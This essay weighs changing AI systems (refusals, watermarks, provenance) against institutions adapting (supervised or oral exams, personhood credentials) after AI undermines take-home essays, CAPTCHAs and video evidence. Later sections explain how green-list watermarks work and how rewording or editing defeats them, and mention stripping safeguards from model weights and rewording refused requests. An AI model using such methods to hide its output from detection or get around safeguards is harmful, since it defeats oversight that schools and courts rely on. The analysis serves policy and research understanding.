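# When AI and Existing Institutions Conflict: Changing the System or Changing the Institution

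## The two responses and the three main cases

Schools and universities have long used take-home essays, written without supervision, to test whether students can find sources, weigh them and build an argument. Hardly anyone needs the essay itself, but a good one was decent evidence of these skills because a student without them could not easily produce it. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now let anyone get a competent essay in seconds, so such an essay no longer shows that the student has these skills.

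AI defeats several other practices in much the same way, such as websites using puzzles to keep automated programs out and courts accepting recordings as proof that something happened. There are two broad ways to respond. Developers can change the AI system, for example by making it decline to write coursework or leave a detectable mark in what it writes. Or the institution can change its own methods, as when a university has students write their essays in an exam hall.

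### How the essay, the CAPTCHA and the recording worked

*Generative AI as a Design Variable* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an assessment as a chain of inference. The examiner starts from a claim about what a student can do, sets a task that should draw out the skill, and applies scoring rules that turn the student's work into evidence for the claim. For example, a rule might treat a correct answer to a physics problem as evidence that the student understands the physics. If a language model supplied the answer, the answer may still be scored correctly, but the score is no longer evidence of the student's understanding. Students outsourced their work before AI, and Gao and colleagues mention homework-help websites as a forerunner. But a student who wanted a ghostwritten essay used to have to find a writer and usually pay one, which probably kept the practice rare enough that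 teachers could still trust grades.

How much of the link survives depends on what the school collects. According to *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026), a take-home essay can still test judgement if students must frame the question, justify their sources, explain their revisions and defend their claims. The essay may not test judgement if the grader sees only a polished final text.

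Economists call a sign that works this way a costly signal. Able people can produce it more easily than others, so producing it is evidence of ability. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured one such signal on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short coding jobs, and gives college essays as another example. Before language models spread, tailoring an application to the job by one standard deviation more raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering a bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Afterwards, tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would finish the job. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that the correlation between tailored cover letters and callbacks on the same platform fell by 52% once the site offered its own AI writing tool.

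A CAPTCHA is an automated test that most people pass and programs fail, such as a distorted word to retype. A correct answer serves as the sign that a person is present. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues set out the theory in *CAPTCHA* in 2003 and illustrated the need for such tests with a 1999 online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs to vote for their own schools. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000.

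Their definition requires that at least a fraction α of people pass the test with probability greater than β. It also requires that anyone who has a program that passes with probability greater than η can use it to solve a "hard AI problem", meaning a problem that no current program solves and that AI researchers agree is hard. As long as people pass more often than programs, a website can widen the gap by giving each visitor several puzzles. A program that passes one puzzle in ten, for example, will pass two in a row only one time in a hundred. But the number of puzzles needed can grow as 1/(β − η)², so halving the gap can quadruple the work for each human visitor. Once the gap closes, adding puzzles doesn't help. Von Ahn and colleagues wrote that many AI researchers expected all hard AI problems to be solved eventually, and they proposed switching to a different problem whenever one was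 solved. That works only while there are still problems that are easy for people and hard for programs.

A recording is physically linked to the event it shows. For most of the history of film, filming an event was by far the easiest way to get convincing footage of it. Courts still require authentication, which means the party offering a recording has to show that it is what they say it is. But *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a 2025 review, notes that people often treat video as the "gold standard for proof", and that deepfakes (realistic recordings that AI fabricates or alters) put this standing in doubt.

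They do so even when nobody has faked the recording in question. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, a philosophy paper from 2023, explains why. If nearly every video a person watches is genuine, nearly every belief they form from those videos is true. But if they could easily have seen a convincing fake instead, those true beliefs are "unsafe", meaning they could easily have been false. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, also from 2023, describes the practical problem. People may come to trust all online video less, and someone embarrassed by a genuine recording can call it fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

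Something similar happens in the other two cases. Honest students come under suspicion once a school stops trusting essays. Puzzles meant to block programs also shut out people who struggle with them. Von Ahn and colleagues already warned that colour-blind visitors might do badly on some tests.

### Where each response acts

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from an AI capability to its bad effects into five steps, which help show where each of the two responses fits. The steps are development, when someone creates the capability; diffusion, when it becomes available to users; use, when someone applies it in a way that could cause harm; initial harm, the first harmful event that follows; and impact, the further consequences of that event.

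Interventions on the first two steps are "capability-modifying" because they change which capabilities exist and who can access them. Adaptation, as Bernardi and colleagues use the term, takes both as fixed and reduces the expected damage at later steps in three ways. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly. Defence tries to stop the use from causing the initial harm when it does occur. Remedy limits what follows from that initial harm. The paper compares the division to climate policy, where mitigation cuts emissions and adaptation prepares for the warming that happens anyway.

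Their worked examples are election manipulation, attacks on infrastructure and loss of control to AI decision-makers, but the essay also fits. They advise choosing one step first and working out the others from it. For the essay, the initial harm can be a grade that credits a student with a skill the student has not shown.

| Step | The essay case | What could intervene just before it |
|---|---|---|
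| Development | A company trains a model that writes competent essays | Train the model to refuse coursework, or to write text that is easier to identify |
| Diffusion | Students get access to the model | Offer it only through a service that marks its output; close accounts that break the rules |
| Use | A student hands in an essay that the model wrote | Avoidance: hold the test under supervision; punish undeclared use |
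| Initial harm | The grader gives credit for a skill the student has not shown | Defence: question the student about the essay; run detection software |
| Impact | The student moves on without the skill, and employers and later teachers rely on the grade | Remedy: re-examine the student; give that grade less weight |

The table separates measures that schools tend to discuss together. Supervised exams and oral tests are both forms of secure assessment, in which someone watches closely enough to know that the work is the student's own. But supervision removes the opportunity to use the model, while an oral test on an essay written at home leaves that opportunity in place and blocks the false grade. Punishment also belongs under avoidance because it is meant to deter, but it deters only students who expect to be caught, so the strength of a rule against AI use depends on the school's ability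 to detect violations.

A built-in fix is a change to an AI system or its outputs meant to prevent a conflict of this kind. The term is narrower than capability modification, which also includes a company's decision not to train a model or to delay its release. The simplest built-in fix is a refusal, where the system declines to do what the user asks. Institutional adaptation takes AI capabilities as given and changes the rules or methods of a school, court, website or other body. This is also narrower than Bernardi and colleagues' term, which includes things like public awareness campaigns.

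Both responses are also possible in the other two cases. A developer can train a model to refuse to solve CAPTCHAs, or a website can replace the puzzle with a request for a personhood credential, a digital token showing that its holder is a real person without revealing which one. The maker of a video generator can attach a signed label to every clip it produces, or a court can require testimony from the person who filmed a video offered as evidence.

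### Marks need a reader

A refusal works without any help from the school or the court, but watermarks and provenance records need that help. These marks blur the line between the two responses because a developer adds them, which makes them look like built-in fixes. A watermark is a statistical pattern placed in AI output that software with the right key can detect. A provenance record is signed data attached to a file that gives the file's origin and edit history.

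Yet Bernardi and colleagues include such marks at several points on their chain. Their development interventions include making outputs easier to identify as AI-made. Under diffusion, they list watermarks and "content provenance tags" as safeguards for a company that keeps its model behind its own service. In the election example, content provenance is a defence, alongside detection tools. They also describe watermarking as a way to trace, after the fact, where people have used AI.

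They do this knowingly, since they say that one intervention can affect several points. A watermark has no effect until an institution reads it and acts. For it to prevent a false grade, the developer has to insert the watermark and give the school a key or a checking service. The school, which the developer doesn't control, then has to run the check, decide how much weight to give a positive result, and give the student a way to contest it. Similarly, a court that receives a video with no provenance record has to decide whether to count the absence against the video, when most genuine recordings may have no record either.

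Detectors also blur the distinction between changing the system and changing the institution. A detector is software that estimates whether content was made by AI, with or without a watermark to look for. A school can use a detector that doesn't rely on a watermark without the developer's cooperation, so adopting one counts as institutional adaptation even though the detector is technology. Its characteristic mistake is the false positive, in which it classes a student's own work as AI-made and the student bears the consequences.

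Some conflicts may need action from both AI developers and institutions. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points to institutions where only the effort required has kept people from sending hundreds of comments or filings. AI removes that effort. If AI agents start to swamp public submission systems, Großmann wants developers and institutions to work directly with each other on the problem.

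### Cost, durability and legitimacy

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made an early case for adaptation in January 2023, two months after the company released ChatGPT. Public schools in New York City, Los Angeles and Seattle had already banned the chatbot. In an interview with Connie Loizos of StrictlyVC, a venture-capital newsletter, Altman called generative text "something we all need to adapt to", Business Insider reported. Gizmodo quoted him as saying that calculators had changed what maths classes tested and that this was "a more extreme version of that". He said OpenAI would try watermarks and other aids for teachers, but "a determined person will get around them". *ChatGPT*, a Euronews article (Bello, 2023), reported that the company was exploring such tools only because they were "important for the transition".

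Altman ran the company whose product had caused the trouble, so his remark is better read as a position than as evidence. In it, he predicts that marks would help for a while and then stop helping. He does not explain what adapting would require of schools, or why they should accept that task from a company that had not consulted them. A response can do well on one of these matters and badly on another.

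Cost includes money, staff time and the burden on people who did nothing wrong. It can fall on unexpected people. When cover letters lost their value on Freelancer.com, employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with callbacks rose by 22%. Nobody planned this change, and Cui and colleagues warn that it may favour established workers over newcomers.

Durability is how long a fix keeps working as AI improves and spreads. One company's chatbot may keep refusing a request, but that may not help a school much if students can use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

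A fix is legitimate if the people bound by it have reason to accept who made it, how it was made and how they can challenge it. A student accused based on a private company's secret key has grounds to object even if the accusation is correct.

Adaptation to AI has no long record of success. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts to make society resilient to AI "uneven and largely untested". There are four kinds of evidence, each better suited to some of these questions than to others. Theory helps mostly with durability. A proof can establish that a watermark will fail against an attacker with certain means, but not whether students will bother to attack it. Von Ahn and colleagues also point out that nobody can prove a program will never pass a test that people pass, since on a mechanistic view the human brain is such a program. Experiments can isolate a cause. Ansari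 (2026), in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*, cites a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 secondary-school pupils in which unguided access to AI raised scores in maths practice and lowered them on an unaided exam in the same session. But experimenters usually decide how their subjects may use AI, whereas students outside experiments choose for themselves and their teachers react.

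Field measurements capture those reactions but mix them together. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared grades before and after ChatGPT's release across 72,730 course offerings. It found no robust extra rise in courses that relied more on unsupervised work, and could rule out an average effect above 0.11 points on a four-point scale. Earlier studies in Israel and Texas did find a rise, of roughly similar size. The small effect might mean that AI hardly changed grades, or that instructors had adapted, since the syllabuses show courses moving away from unsupervised work after a peak during the pandemic, a shift that began before ChatGPT. Institutional records, such as university policies and court rules, are the best source on legitimacy because they show who made a rule and what appeal it allows.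 They are weaker evidence of what happens in practice. Ansari, who coded 55 policy documents, most of them from universities, cautions that they record declared policy and cannot show what staff and students do.

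## Arguments about cost, responsibility and legitimacy

A university and an AI company could each act against machine-written essays, but each would probably prefer that the other did. Similar problems arise in law over car crashes and pollution. In a 1970 book on accident law, the Yale law professor Guido Calabresi proposed assigning responsibility to the party who can prevent the harm most cheaply, often called the least-cost avoider. The aim is to minimize the combined cost of accidents and their prevention, regardless of who is to blame. If a company could stop ghostwritten coursework with a small change to its training, while universities could stop it only by hiring exam halls, the company should act. If the change would stop hardly anyone, the universities should act, even though they didn't cause the problem.

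Often nobody knows who the least-cost avoider is. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) advises that the cost should then fall on whoever could most easily correct a mistake by getting the right party to act. By that test, AI companies seem the better party to bear the cost at first, at least while there are few of them. A handful of companies could pay universities to hold oral exams, but thousands of universities would struggle to jointly pay the companies for refusals, since each would benefit whether or not it contributed.

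Calabresi and Melamed give three grounds for choosing a legal rule: efficiency, the distribution of wealth, and other considerations of justice. They imagine two neighbours, one who likes noise and one who likes silence. If the law allows noise, the one who likes silence has to buy quiet from the other and ends up poorer than under the opposite rule. Universities are in a similar position if companies may release essay-writing models freely, because they then have to pay to make their grades trustworthy again. So even if in-person exams are the cheapest remedy, it doesn't follow that universities should pay for them.

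Richard Posner, a judge and another founder of the economic study of law, thought the principle was a useful starting point but complained that Calabresi had applied it without empirical evidence. Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, gives the example of workplace injuries. Calabresi had asserted that they fell enormously once automatic compensation replaced lawsuits, but later research left it unclear whether they fell at all, and they may have risen because workers took less care. Posner also objected to rejecting a system merely because it was imperfect. He preferred to ask how an entrenched institution could be improved, and to count the failures of government as well as those of markets. Similarly, students will get around some refusals and examiners will misjudge some oral exams, so it is more useful to compare how the two measures would work in practice.

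### Harm that either side could prevent

Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, test the principle on accidents that either of two strangers could prevent alone. Suppose two barges will collide unless one of them turns. Each skipper knows their own cost of turning but not the other's. If the barges collide, a court determines which skipper could have turned at lower cost and makes that skipper pay. Each is therefore tempted to hold course, because the other may turn or, if they collide, may be found to have had the lower cost.

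Their estimate of how much this temptation matters is doubtful. In their simplest example, each side's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and the full harm. Ideally, each side would act whenever its cost is below 50% of the harm, but by their formula each acts only below about 38%. The formula multiplies the chance that the other side fails to act by the chance that the other side has the higher cost, but these aren't independent, because a side fails to act when its cost is high. With the correct joint probability, the threshold in this example is 50% and there is no shortfall. Some shortfall remains when the two sides' costs follow different distributions, as those of a software company and a university surely do.

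Each side is tempted to wait for the other even when no court is involved. A university that expects good watermarks may put off reforming its exams, and a company that expects universities to reform their exams has little reason to spend money on watermarks. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa prefer a fine for failing to take care, whether or not harm follows, so that nobody gains by waiting. They admit that this assumes an ideal regulator and ignores problems such as capture by industry. They also consider letting a party that takes care recover its costs from the party that could have taken care more cheaply. Under such a rule, a university could bill an AI company for its oral exams if a refusal by the AI would have been cheaper. They concede that this would be hard to run in ordinary accident cases, because money would have to change hands even when nothing went wrong.

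Their model covers "alternative care", where one side's effort makes the other's less useful. A chatbot's refusal to do coursework and a supervised exam roughly fit this description, since the refusal adds little if students take the exam without laptops. In joint care, each side's effort makes the other's more useful, so looking for a single least-cost avoider is a mistake. Watermarks are an example, because they help only if the school checks for them.

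### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that ghostwritten essays do 100 units of harm a year at a group of universities if nobody acts. A built-in fix, here a refusal, costs developers 5 units a year and deprives users of 20 units of legitimate help, such as a sample answer a teacher wanted for a class. Some companies' models don't refuse, so the fix stops only 40% of the harm. Adaptation costs the universities 50 units a year and stops 90% of the harm.

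| Response (invented figures, units per year) | Cost of the measure | Legitimate use lost | Harm left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Built-in fix, many suppliers | 5 | 20 | 60 | 85 |
| Adaptation | 50 | 0 | 10 | 60 |
| Built-in fix, few suppliers | 5 | 20 | 10 | 35 |
| The same fix a year later, after models spread | 5 | 20 | 37 | 62 |
| Adaptation plus built-in fix, many suppliers | 55 | 20 | 6 | 81 |

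Adaptation costs ten times as much to run as the fix, but it still has the lower total, 60 against 85, because it stops much more of the harm. If only a few companies could supply a capable model and all of them trained it to refuse, the fix might stop 90% of the harm, and its total would be 35, far better than adaptation's. But models spread, and if the share of harm that the fix stops falls by three tenths in a year, from 90% to 63%, its total rises to 62 and adaptation is slightly better. The fix beats adaptation only while it stops more than 65% of the harm. After four years of decline at that rate, it would stop about 22% and its total would be 103, which is worse than doing nothing.

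The zero in the adaptation row favors adaptation by leaving out some losses. A three-hour exam can't test whether a student can work on one question for a month, and some students perform below their ability when supervised. If these losses came to more than 25 a year, even the weak fix in the second row would be better than adaptation.

Doing both isn't worthwhile here, because adaptation leaves only 10 units of harm and the fix costs 25. Combining measures can be worthwhile when each works only with the other. Suppose a watermark costs developers 5 and doesn't interfere with legitimate use, while checking for it and hearing appeals costs the universities 10. Neither measure reduces harm alone, but together they prevent 60% of it. The total, including the remaining harm, is 55, slightly less than the 60 for adaptation alone.

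Doing both for a while can also cost less than doing either alone. Suppose, in the case with few suppliers, that universities need a year to set up the new exams, during which they spend the 50 and prevent nothing. If the fix runs for that year and then lapses, the first year costs 85 and each later year 60, or 265 over four years. Relying on the weakening fix throughout costs 272, and setting up the exams without any fix costs 330. Similarly, Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a company widens access to a new model gradually, to give society time to adapt. For some technologies, both kinds of measure are permanent. An article in Lawfare, which publishes legal and policy analysis, points to aviation, where the US regulator approves each new aeroplane and other rules cover who may fly it, how to maintain it and where it may land.

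The totals do not show who pays. When suppliers are few, the fix costs 35 in all and is clearly the best choice, but the developers and their users bear 25 of that while the universities get the benefit. A company that considers only its own accounts will not make the fix, and the universities, facing 100 units of harm, will then adapt at a cost of 60. If bargaining were free, the universities could pay the company to refuse and everyone could come out ahead, as Calabresi and Melamed's argument implies. Because bargaining is not free, the fact that institutions are adapting is poor evidence that adaptation was cheaper.

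### The case for adaptation

Bernardi and colleagues expect any policy that relies on controlling models to face the same shrinking share as in the example. They point to the falling price of training. The computing for GPT-3, a language model OpenAI trained in 2020, cost at least an estimated $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, an estimated 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. As the number of developers grows, so does the variety in what they allow. Mistral, for example, released some models without safeguards so that users could test and refine their own.

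Small teams with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can also often remove its safeguards cheaply. Restricting access to the weights helps only while the restriction holds, and Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company made it available to researchers on request. Safeguards that work tend to block good uses along with bad ones. A model with less information about viruses may be less useful to a bioterrorist, but also to a student or a scientist fighting disease.

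Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take this last point further in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that refusals will always be brittle because the harm in a request usually depends on context that the model doesn't have. A request for a persuasive email, for example, may not show whether the email is for marketing or phishing. Coursework may be even harder to judge, because a student who wants to hand in an essay on the causes of the First World War may type exactly the same words as a teacher who wants a sample for class. Developers could give the model more context, such as the user's search history, but this would create new ways to steal personal data. It would also break a basic rule of computer security that no component should have more access than it needs.

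Those who favour changing the institution would put the main defences downstream of the AI system, where the attacker has to act. Email filters and staff training already catch phishing messages, whether a person or an AI wrote them. Supervised exams likewise stop ghostwriting by a chatbot, a website or a relative.

The comparison with phishing may overstate the case for adaptation, though. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that training a model to refuse can create friction for "casual threat actors", and a tired student working at midnight fits that description. A safeguard that a criminal gang can quickly defeat might still deter many undergraduates, and experiments could measure how many.

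Their broader strategy is resilience, which they define, following Marchant and Stevens, as a system's capacity to deal with harm and absorb shocks while keeping its core functions. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can obtain powerful AI. Nonproliferation puts control as high up as possible, with governments or model developers, so a single leak or cheaper training method can undo it. Under resilience, control usually sits as low as possible, with the organisations and people who use AI, and a failure in one place need not spread. For example, if one university's new exam works badly, other universities can avoid it.

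In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened yet, burdens those who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They argue that the more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification must be. A law making every chatbot refuse coursework would do fairly well on the first count, since the harm is already visible, and on the third if a legislature passed it after debate. It would do badly on the second, because it would burden companies and millions of honest users to stop some students from cheating.

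Kapoor and Narayanan also recall that the US government once imposed export controls on encryption software and proposed building in access for itself, arguing that criminals would use encryption. Courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, and encryption went on to make online banking possible. The example shows that controls at the source can prevent a great deal of valuable use, but not that they usually do. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves mention dynamite as a case where society accepted stronger government powers.

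Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's cases are cyberattacks and biological weapons, which are very different from coursework. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say they should have been clearer that resilience is also important for more diffuse risks. A review in Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars discuss one another's work, notes that their argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes. Someone could accept their argument about catastrophic risk and still want a law requiring video generators to label their output.

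### What adaptation may cost the institution

Adaptation may be too slow. Bernardi and colleagues, who present it as a complement to controls on AI rather than a replacement, note that societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and that AI may raise problems faster than institutions can solve them. *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will change the economy over decades because firms have to reorganise before they benefit, which would give institutions more time. But this delay applies to organisations, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI. Students don't have to wait either. They were using ChatGPT within weeks of its release, while a university may need a committee, a consultation and a new academic year to change an exam. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to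 their first essay, argues that gradual effects don't imply that AI resembles earlier technologies, though it accepts that their policy conclusions may be right anyway.

A deeper objection is that AI may damage institutions' ability to adapt. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey argue that institutions such as universities and courts survive by changing within a framework of settled roles and rules. They can do so because people inside and outside the institution believe in its purpose and competence, and everyday dealings between people maintain that belief. Hartzog and Silbey think AI undermines this in several ways. People hand skilled work to machines and lose the skill. Automated decisions remove the moments when someone might have stopped to object. And people who deal with machines deal less with each other, so they have fewer chances to argue in good faith and build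 a shared purpose.

They conclude that current AI systems are "a death sentence for civic institutions", which is much stronger than their argument supports. The argument rests mainly on sociological theory about how institutions keep their legitimacy, which can identify a danger without showing how large it is or how fast it grows. The argument also mostly concerns institutions' own use of AI, while the conflicts over essays and recordings often begin when outsiders use it.

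For anyone choosing between responses, the argument is most useful for telling one kind of adaptation from another. An oral exam puts a teacher and a student in a room together, which is the sort of contact Hartzog and Silbey want to protect. A university that runs every essay through a detector and lets software mark the essays that pass has also adapted, but by handing over judgement and cutting out conversation. Their example of healthy change is the March of Dimes, an American charity that set out to cure polio and turned to birth defects and infant mortality once the vaccine had succeeded. It made that change through its own structure and for its own reasons.

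*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry to whole societies. Governments and markets have served people tolerably well in part because they needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI does more and more of this, those systems have less reason to respond to human wishes, even if nobody intends that result. Bernardi and colleagues give a similar example, in which each step can be a reasonable adaptation to the one before: institutions rely on AI for decisions because it looks cheaper or better, the resulting records become too hard for people to check, and the institutions bring in AI to audit the AI.

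Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to keep control, with supervising AI becoming a growing part of many jobs, though they present this as the most typical outcome rather than a certain one. Even if they're right about society as a whole, a single court or school can still give away too much control. The gradual-disempowerment argument is a reason not to judge each adaptation only by the time and money it saves this year. It isn't a reason to reject adaptation in general, since refusals also leave important choices to AI systems and the companies that train them.

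Kapoor and Narayanan recommend resilience partly because it "does not impose costs on AI companies". A head teacher who now has to find invigilators may see that as the problem. The school didn't choose the technology or profit from selling it, and it had a working method of assessment before the technology arrived. Calling the school the least-cost avoider doesn't answer this complaint and may even strengthen it, because a party that copes well would keep getting the work.

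One reply is that many schools, courts and their users gain from AI too, but the gains and the costs may fall on different people. A better reply is that one party can make the change while another pays for it, as Calabresi and Melamed's distinction between efficiency and distribution allows. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that governments consider taxing AI companies to fund the arts and journalism, which they say AI has harmed, and the same tax could pay for exam rooms. A tax is cruder than Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa's idea of recovering the cost of precautions, but it doesn't require proof of which model wrote which essay. It would miss developers who give their models away and earn nothing from them. It would also need a legislature to act, and Kapoor and Narayanan observe that governments have so far invested little in resilience, in part because it takes many agencies working together.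 Restricting companies is easier and, as they admit, more "morally satisfying".

### Who decides, who can object and who bears the errors

A refusal is a kind of rule, even if nobody calls it one. Lawrence Lessig, then a law professor at Harvard, made the general argument about software in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* (2000). He argued that code, meaning the software and hardware that make the online world what it is, regulates behaviour much as law does. The internet's basic protocols pass data along without identifying its contents or sender, which made it hard to censor speech or stop people from sharing illegal copies of music. No legislature had debated whether speech should be so free or copying so easy.

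Lessig's main example was identification. A driver's licence reveals its holder's name, age and address even when the only question is whether they may drive. Programmers could design an online certificate to prove that someone is an adult and reveal nothing else, or to reveal everything on file. They will protect privacy if the market or the law gives them a reason to. Designers of personhood credentials face the same choice today. Lessig did not assume that government would choose better, and he thought it right to let the market develop first. But he wanted people to test what the market produced against constitutional values, as they test statutes, because somebody would choose those values in any case.

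Law usually comes with procedures that code lacks. A driver who speeds on the way to a hospital can explain it to a judge afterwards, but a user whom a chatbot refuses has nobody to appeal to and may not learn what the rule was. Refusals are also less transparent than the protocols Lessig wrote about, because developers instil them through training and can't fully predict when they will occur. But they are easier to get around, since the user can reword the request or go to a competitor.

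The legitimacy of a rule about what an AI system may do depends on who decided it, whether people can challenge the decision, and who bears the consequences of errors. When a company trains its chatbot to refuse to do coursework, staff who answer to managers and investors make the decision. Teachers and students have no vote, although the staff may choose to consult teachers. The staff can also reverse the policy a month later.

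Users and schools also have little power to challenge the chatbot's decisions. A user who thinks a refusal is mistaken can cancel a subscription, which puts some pressure on the company if enough others do the same. A school that thinks the chatbot refuses too little can't even do that, because it isn't the customer. If the chatbot wrongly refuses, the user loses help and the company may lose the user, but if it wrongly complies, it harms the school and honest classmates, whose grades now mean less. The company notices wrongful refusals sooner, so a voluntary refusal policy is likely to be laxer than schools would like, unless a scandal pushes the company to be stricter.

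A public regulator that required all chatbots to refuse coursework would have a better claim to decide, because a legislature would have given it the power and it would normally have to publish the rule and its reasons. Companies could challenge the rule in court, and voters could punish the government that backed it. But a user who was unreasonably refused help might be no better off, since suing the regulator would take too long to help someone who needs to finish an assignment that night.

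Proper procedure isn't enough to make a restriction legitimate. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They cite the dispute over California's AI safety bill, in which many of the scholars who opposed it thought the government was overstepping its authority on unconvincing grounds. A universal ban on help with coursework would probably fail their test, because it would limit every adult to protect a method of assessment that schools could change. A duty to tell schools how to check for a watermark would restrict much less and be easier to justify. More procedure also doesn't always increase legitimacy. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley's warning that agencies preoccupied with procedure can perform so badly that they lose the public trust the procedure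 was meant to earn.

The regulator does worst on errors because its mistakes can affect every chatbot. Users can leave one company's chatbot if it refuses too much, but if a rule makes all of them do so, the only alternatives may be open-weight models that ignore the rule. Those models suit someone determined to cheat better than a teacher with little time. Any rule will also produce some errors even when everyone is careful. Accident law has traditionally made either the injurer or the victim bear the whole loss in such cases, and *Sharing Residual Liability* examines whether splitting it would work better. A regulator could adopt that idea by requiring developers to help pay for appeals by students whom a watermark check wrongly accuses. Otherwise, the students bear the whole loss even though they chose neither the chatbot nor the rule.

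## What mathematics says about watermarks, provenance records and detectors

A developer that adds a watermark chooses the pattern at random, so it can calculate in advance how often a check for the pattern will wrongly flag human writing. Other detectors have no such guarantee, because they rely on whatever differences happen to exist between human and AI writing. Mathematics also sets limits on how much editing a watermark can survive and how well any detector can work without one.

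### The green-list watermark

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, often 50,000 or more, converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random according to them. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, hide a pattern in these choices:

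1. Software feeds the previous token into a hash function, a fixed procedure whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input.
2. The output starts a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The same previous token always produces the same split.
3. The software adds a constant to the score of every green token, which makes green tokens more likely.
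4. The model picks its next token using the adjusted scores, and the process repeats.

Readers are unlikely to notice the watermark, because several words usually fit. Where only one word fits, the bonus makes little difference. After "Barack", the model will almost certainly write "Obama", whichever list that word is on. A cruder version of the scheme, which bans red tokens altogether, would sometimes stop the model from writing the name.

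Checking a text doesn't require the model. Anyone who has the hash function and the generator can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. Call this count G, the length of the text T and the green share of the vocabulary g. A writer who knows nothing about the lists should produce about gT green tokens, and the test measures how many standard deviations the actual count lies above that:

z = (G − gT) / √(Tg(1 − g))

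For 200 tokens and g = 0.5, the expected count is 100 and the standard deviation is about 7.1, so a passage with 130 green tokens has a z of about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which unmarked text should exceed about 3 times in 100,000. If a student rewords the passage and the count falls to 112, z drops to about 1.7. About 1 in 22 human passages would score that high by chance, so a school couldn't fairly act on that score.

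The same 56% share of green tokens would be much stronger evidence in a longer text, because z grows with the square root of the length and reaches 4 at about 1,100 tokens. Rewording that hides the mark in a paragraph or two may not hide it in a full essay. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that removing the cruder version of the mark from a long text requires changing about a quarter of its tokens, even for someone who knows the lists.

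The scheme works badly when the model has little choice of next word. In a test on about 500 unaltered passages of 200 tokens from a small model, the average passage had 159.5 green tokens and 98.4% passed the threshold. Most of the failures were passages where each word largely determined the next, typically because the model was repeating memorised text. A standard proof or a few lines of code may leave far less choice than an essay on the causes of a war.

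The figure of 3 in 100,000 can also be too low. A human text that keeps repeating one phrase can collect green tokens by accident, although counting each repeated phrase only once mostly fixes this. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) found in large-scale tests that the theoretical thresholds greatly underestimate false positives when the target rate is very small. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) shows that if the same watermark also identifies the user, false positives increase with the number of keys. If a company gave each of a million users a key and tested an essay against all the keys at a threshold of 4, an essay by someone who had never used the chatbot would match about 30 users by chance.

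### How much editing a watermark can survive

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without making the output noticeably worse. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. The first is that the attacker can tell whether an answer is as good as the original. The second is that the attacker can make small changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and that enough of these changes can lead to a wide range of other good answers. The attacker does not need to have the key or know which scheme the developer used.

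The result depends on what the attacker has to preserve. A cheating student can change the essay's meaning as long as it would still get the same grade. A watermark with few false positives can cover only a small share of the essays that would get that grade, since otherwise it would flag many human essays too. Most of these essays are therefore unmarked, and a student who can freely change the essay while keeping its grade will very probably end up with an unmarked one.

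Zhang and colleagues expect both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as AI improves, partly because a model that can write a good essay can usually judge one. That would make durable watermarks harder to achieve. But the theorem does not rule out what they call weak watermarks, which survive only specified kinds of change. At a minimum, a weak watermark catches text that someone has copied and pasted, and they accept that it can make cheating "more expensive or inconvenient".

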